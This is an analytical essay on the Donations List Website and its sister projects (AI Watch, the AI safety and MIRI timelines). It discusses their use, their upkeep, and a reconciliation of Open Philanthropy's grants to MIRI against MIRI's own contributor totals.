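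In April 2026, Longterm Wiki, a reference site on long-term risks, imported 90,545 records from the Donations List Website. This is a much larger share of the database, but the number of records copied does not measure how many people have looked at them.

One reader of Rice's tutorial had just used DLW to find out who ultimately funded their own work. They wanted to be open about this with people outside effective altruism, and DLW was the first source they found that let them trace the money fairly accurately. Like Rice, the reader followed money through an intermediary, but they didn't need Org Watch because they already knew who had paid them.

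The timelines have had some outside use too. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on MIRI lists the wiki's MIRI timeline as a source, and in July 2022 Leo (2022) changed the credit from Rice alone to Rice and others. The AI safety timeline's section for mentions elsewhere lists only a December 2017 tweet with a screenshot of the rows up to 2002. The tweet's point was that most events in AI safety were recent, since these rows made up only a fifth of the timeline.

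None of these users seems to have combined DLW with AI Watch or Org Watch, as Rice did.

### Whether the work was worth it

One commenter on the tutorial describes DLW as "a huge amount of work" for "a somewhat uncertain impact". Rice's most relevant answer is to a different reader, who had asked who the site was for. He says it is for people who think about effective giving, the flow of money between nonprofits and real-world decisions, and gives four examples of people who had already collected or analyzed this kind of data themselves. They include Ryan Carey, who had analyzed Open Philanthropy's grants, and Michael Dickens, who had written a post on where various people donated in 2017. Rice thought that DLW, or an improved version, could do all of this in one place and keep it up to date.

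The examples show that people wanted the data, but not that they would use DLW. Better evidence is that the reader who paid $645 towards the work called the service "pretty valuable", though mainly for keeping track of Open Philanthropy. That is a narrower benefit than Rice had in mind, since Open Philanthropy already publishes its own grants.

OpenBook, which came later, is better evidence of the project's value. Its maker could concentrate on the interface because Naik and Rice had already gathered most of the data. But much of the work on DLW went into recording donations that OpenBook left out. The commenter's doubt seems reasonable for the database as a whole, but less so for the part about effective altruism.

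### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Readers can check some of the figures against MIRI's own list of contributors. The AI safety timeline has four Open Philanthropy grants to MIRI: $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017, $2,112,500 in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. They add up to $14,062,500. An October 2025 copy of MIRI's list gives a total of $14,758,050 from Open Philanthropy, which is $695,550, or about 5%, more. MIRI had last updated the list on November 13, 2021.

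Almost all of it has a simple explanation:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four grants in the AI safety timeline | $14,062,500 |
| Later increase in the 2019 grant | $540,000 |
| Retraining grant, June 2018 | $150,000 |
| Rounding of the 2020 grant, which was $7,703,750 | $3,750 |
| **Total from Open Philanthropy's pages** | **$14,756,250** |
| Still unexplained | $1,800 |
| **MIRI's total, November 2021** | **$14,758,050** |

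The increase in the 2019 grant accounts for 78% of the gap. Open Philanthropy confirmed in a note that it added the money in November 2019, two months after an editor copied the lower figure into the MIRI timeline.

Open Philanthropy explains that the retraining grant paid for stipends and guidance for programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI safety. Its absence from the timeline is consistent with the inclusion criteria, under which some grants may be missing because they are small. The remaining $1,800 could be matching funds, which MIRI includes in its totals.

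The timeline is also consistent with MIRI's total of $678,994 from the Long-Term Future Fund. It lists grants to MIRI of $488,994, $40,000 and $100,000, and names MIRI as a recipient in April 2019 without giving the amount, which leaves exactly $50,000 for that grant. It matches less well for BERI, listing $900,000 in grants against MIRI's total of $1,101,000, probably because it is missing some of BERI's earlier grants.

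MIRI's own figures also need some care. The version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* updated on April 30, 2026 gives $15,925,143 for Open Philanthropy, an increase of $1,167,093. The increase may reflect grants to AI Impacts rather than new grants to MIRI itself, because five of Open Philanthropy's grants to AI Impacts total $1,166,893, just $200 less. Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $32,000 in 2016 and $100,000 in 2018, the latter through MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* adds $50,000 in 2020 (also through MIRI), $364,893 in 2022 and $620,000 in 2023.

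MIRI probably began to count money for AI Impacts in its own total. Neither organization confirms this, and the sum leaves out another Open Philanthropy grant to AI Impacts, $345,000 for a survey of experts. MIRI would also have had to change its method, because three of the five grants predate the 2021 list. There is some evidence that it revised its figures. Its running total of gifts from one donor, Paul Crowley, fell from $84,381 to $75,934 between the two versions, which should not happen without a revision.

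If this explanation is right, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI almost no new money for its own work between the dates of the two lists. The timeline puts the 2016 and 2018 grants under AI Impacts, so adding up its rows for MIRI would not give the 2026 total even if every row were correct.

### Upkeep in 2025 and 2026

DLW still carries a warning that its data are preliminary. Rice expected DLW to launch by the end of 2019, but the site later listed July 2026 as the target for finishing the first round of development. It is unclear whether Naik met that target.

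About $20.9 billion in DLW is still labeled "FIXME", which programmers use to mark work they need to come back to. Such a large amount must come mostly from big foundations, so it probably has little effect on the AI safety grants. Coverage of those foundations is also uneven. Rice notes that the Gates Foundation's donations are easy to process if they appear in a public database of international aid, and difficult otherwise.

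Late updates matter more for AI safety. In the tutorial, Rice calls the schedule for updating donors and donees "somewhat arbitrary", although he and Naik had written down the steps. The OpenBook team had to add the previous year's grants from Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund because DLW was behind. Rice also expected Naik to keep funding this work, so the pace of updates depended heavily on one person's budget.

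AI Watch was still active on January 30, 2026, when someone last changed its code or data. Its repository then had 138 open issues, which is a lot for a small project. Under AI Watch's instructions, contributors should mark an issue as ready for review when they finish working on it, so some of the 138 are probably requests to add data rather than reports of faults.

AI Watch stores the date of the last major data update for each organization, which is a better guide to whether an entry is current than a recent change to the repository. Rice's instructions include a check for organizations with a job that started or ended after that date, which usually means that someone added data and forgot to change the date. Another check finds people who seem to hold two jobs at the same organization, often because an end date is missing. But if nobody has looked at an organization since 2019, its entry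 can pass both checks and still be years out of date.

The AI safety timeline had fallen further behind. In May 2026, its latest row was dated May 28, 2025, and covered an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The row before it describes a book as scheduled for September 2025, so an editor probably wrote it before the book came out and didn't update it. The table of Google Scholar mentions is from May 2021, and the section on how to update the timeline is empty. The timeline is still useful for earlier years, but readers will need other sources for the past year and for funding since 2022.

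### When the projects agree

Finding the same fact in two of these projects often doesn't confirm it, because the same people work on several of them. These people include Rice and Naik, as well as Sebastian Sanchez, who worked on both AI Watch's data and the graphs in the AI safety timeline. The projects also often use the same sources. For example, both DLW and the timelines ultimately depend on what Open Philanthropy published about its grants.

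Suppose an editor copies an amount incorrectly 5% of the time. If two editors each copy it from the funder, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and the chance that both have the same wrong amount is even lower. If the second editor copies from the first, the chance that both are wrong is at least 5%, so the second record doesn't help confirm the amount.

The AI safety timeline and the MIRI timeline give the same outdated amount for the 2019 grant to MIRI. Agreement between Open Philanthropy and MIRI is much stronger evidence than agreement between the two timelines, because Open Philanthropy paid the money and MIRI received it. The two organizations aren't fully independent sources, since MIRI staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page before publication, but each should have its own accounts.

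The same caution applies to outside sites. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on MIRI, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. This fits the figures above, but the forum's editors must have taken it from someone else's records, most likely MIRI's or Open Philanthropy's. OpenBook and Longterm Wiki copied their data directly from DLW, so they can't be used to confirm DLW's figures.
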